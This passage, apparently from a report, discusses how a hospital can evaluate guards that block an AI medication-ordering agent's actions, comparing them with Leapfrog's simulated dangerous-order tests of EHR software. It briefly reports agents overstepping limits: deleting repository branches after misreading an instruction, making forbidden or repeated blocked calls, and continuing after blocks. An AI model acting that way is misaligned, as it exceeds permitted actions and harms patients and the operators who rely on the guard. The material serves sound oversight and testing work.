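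Denial logs are harder to interpret, because one problem can produce many entries. In the isolation study by Davidovich and colleagues, runs that hit a network restriction averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked an administrator right. The hospital should therefore count affected runs and distinct blocked actions as well as denials. It also has to find out whether the blocks were right. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial, and calls this evidence that the check is doing real work, but a faulty check could produce the same figure.

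Incident reports capture only a small fraction of errors, but they can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes, including one where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Anthropic used such cases to tune its check. Each new kind of incident should also become a case in the regression test.

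### When better detection looks like more failures

A new guard can make recorded failures rise while actual failures fall, because staff notice a larger share of them. This happened with electronic prescribing in the Australian trial. If a guard cut the medication agent's wrong-patient orders from 40 to 20 a month but raised the number staff noticed from four to ten, the agent would appear to have become worse.

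In *LEANGUARD*, the guard stopped 1,702 calls in two sets of runs, whereas the researchers found at least 33 forbidden calls in the unguarded set. These counts aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that the guard made agents break the rules more often. The 33 include only calls that ran and changed something, while the 1,702 include repeated attempts, 551 invalid calls, many of which would probably have failed anyway, and 164 calls that broke only rules stricter than the written policy.

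The hospital can avoid this mistake by having reviewers read the same random share of runs in both groups of wards. Counts of what patients received are useful too, because they don't depend on the guard's log.

Sometimes the scoring creates the failures. On one task in the isolation study, none of the 36 restricted runs passed the original test. Many agents had installed the required tool in a folder they were allowed to use, but the test checked a different location. After the researchers corrected the test, 80.6% of the runs passed.

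### How American hospitals test their ordering software

Since 2008, American hospitals have been able to check their ordering software with simulated dangerous orders. The Leapfrog Group runs the test as part of a voluntary annual survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how a hospital enters invented patients into its own system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records any warning or block. Almost all of the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The score is the share of these orders that the software flags.

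The results below are average scores. Basic checks include allergies and single doses, and advanced checks include daily doses and laboratory results.

| | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug allergies | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drugs unsafe for a patient's illness | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The scores improved, but the software still missed about a third of the dangerous orders in 2018. The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812, so the two years' scores come from different groups of hospitals. Classen and colleagues suspect that hospitals that volunteer care more about safety than the rest, in which case the results for all hospitals nationwide would be worse.

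To meet Leapfrog's standard, a hospital must enter at least 85% of its inpatient drug orders by computer and flag at least 60% of the test's dangerous orders (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026). A hospital can therefore pass while missing up to 40% of the dangerous orders. The share of hospitals that met the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025 (Leapfrog Group, *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*, 2026).

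The test also includes harmless orders. Leapfrog disqualifies a hospital's result if the hospital reports alerts on too many ordinary orders. Other orders test for needless warnings about trivial drug combinations. Holmgren and Bates (2021) explain in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* that these orders affect a separate score, so a hospital can still do well overall while giving its doctors needless warnings.

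Hospitals would find it hard to write rules just for the test. Each hospital gets a slightly different version, and the only missed dangerous orders it learns about are those that could have killed the patient.

Publishing the results may help. In 2017, hospitals that scored just under 50% received a less favourable public rating than those just over it. The following year, the lower-rated hospitals' scores rose by 8.4 percentage points more than the others' (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 16.8). The clearest gains were in basic checks, and Holmgren and Bates found no sign that needless warnings had increased. Hospitals may therefore fix the easier problems first when their scores are published.

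The most useful finding for action guards is that results depend heavily on how a hospital sets up its software. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, studied one commercial set of drug rules. With every alert switched on, it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same product in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. Two of the researchers worked for the company that sells the product. Hospitals turn off some alerts to spare their doctors, so negligence doesn't explain the whole gap. But the results from one group of 16 hospitals are hard to defend, because they shared the same software and drug rules and their 2024 scores still ranged from 26% to 89%.

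### A similar test for agents

Co and colleagues recommend testing AI tools for ordering drugs in a similar way at least once a year. For the medication agent, such a test could contain:

- dangerous orders based on real incidents, which a script submits to the guard in the agent's place
- a harmless look-alike for each dangerous order
- requests that continue after a block, some with a safe alternative and some without
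- requests that require several orders, to see whether the agent leaves one out
- types of failure that the rule writers have not seen

The script is necessary because a good agent might propose a tenfold overdose too rarely to test the guard. The other requests test the agent and guard together. Leapfrog's test counts an alert as a success even if doctors always override it. Counting every block as a success would similarly miss cases where the agent responds with another dangerous order, so testers should follow each request to the end and compare the final orders with the correct ones.

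The hospital should run the test on its own installation, with the rules and permissions it uses. It should report separate scores for dangerous orders stopped, harmless orders blocked and requests completed safely, and list every potentially fatal order that got through. Each run should draw different cases from a larger collection, so that nobody can adjust the guard to fit them. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model, tools or rules change, because a new model may respond differently to the same block.
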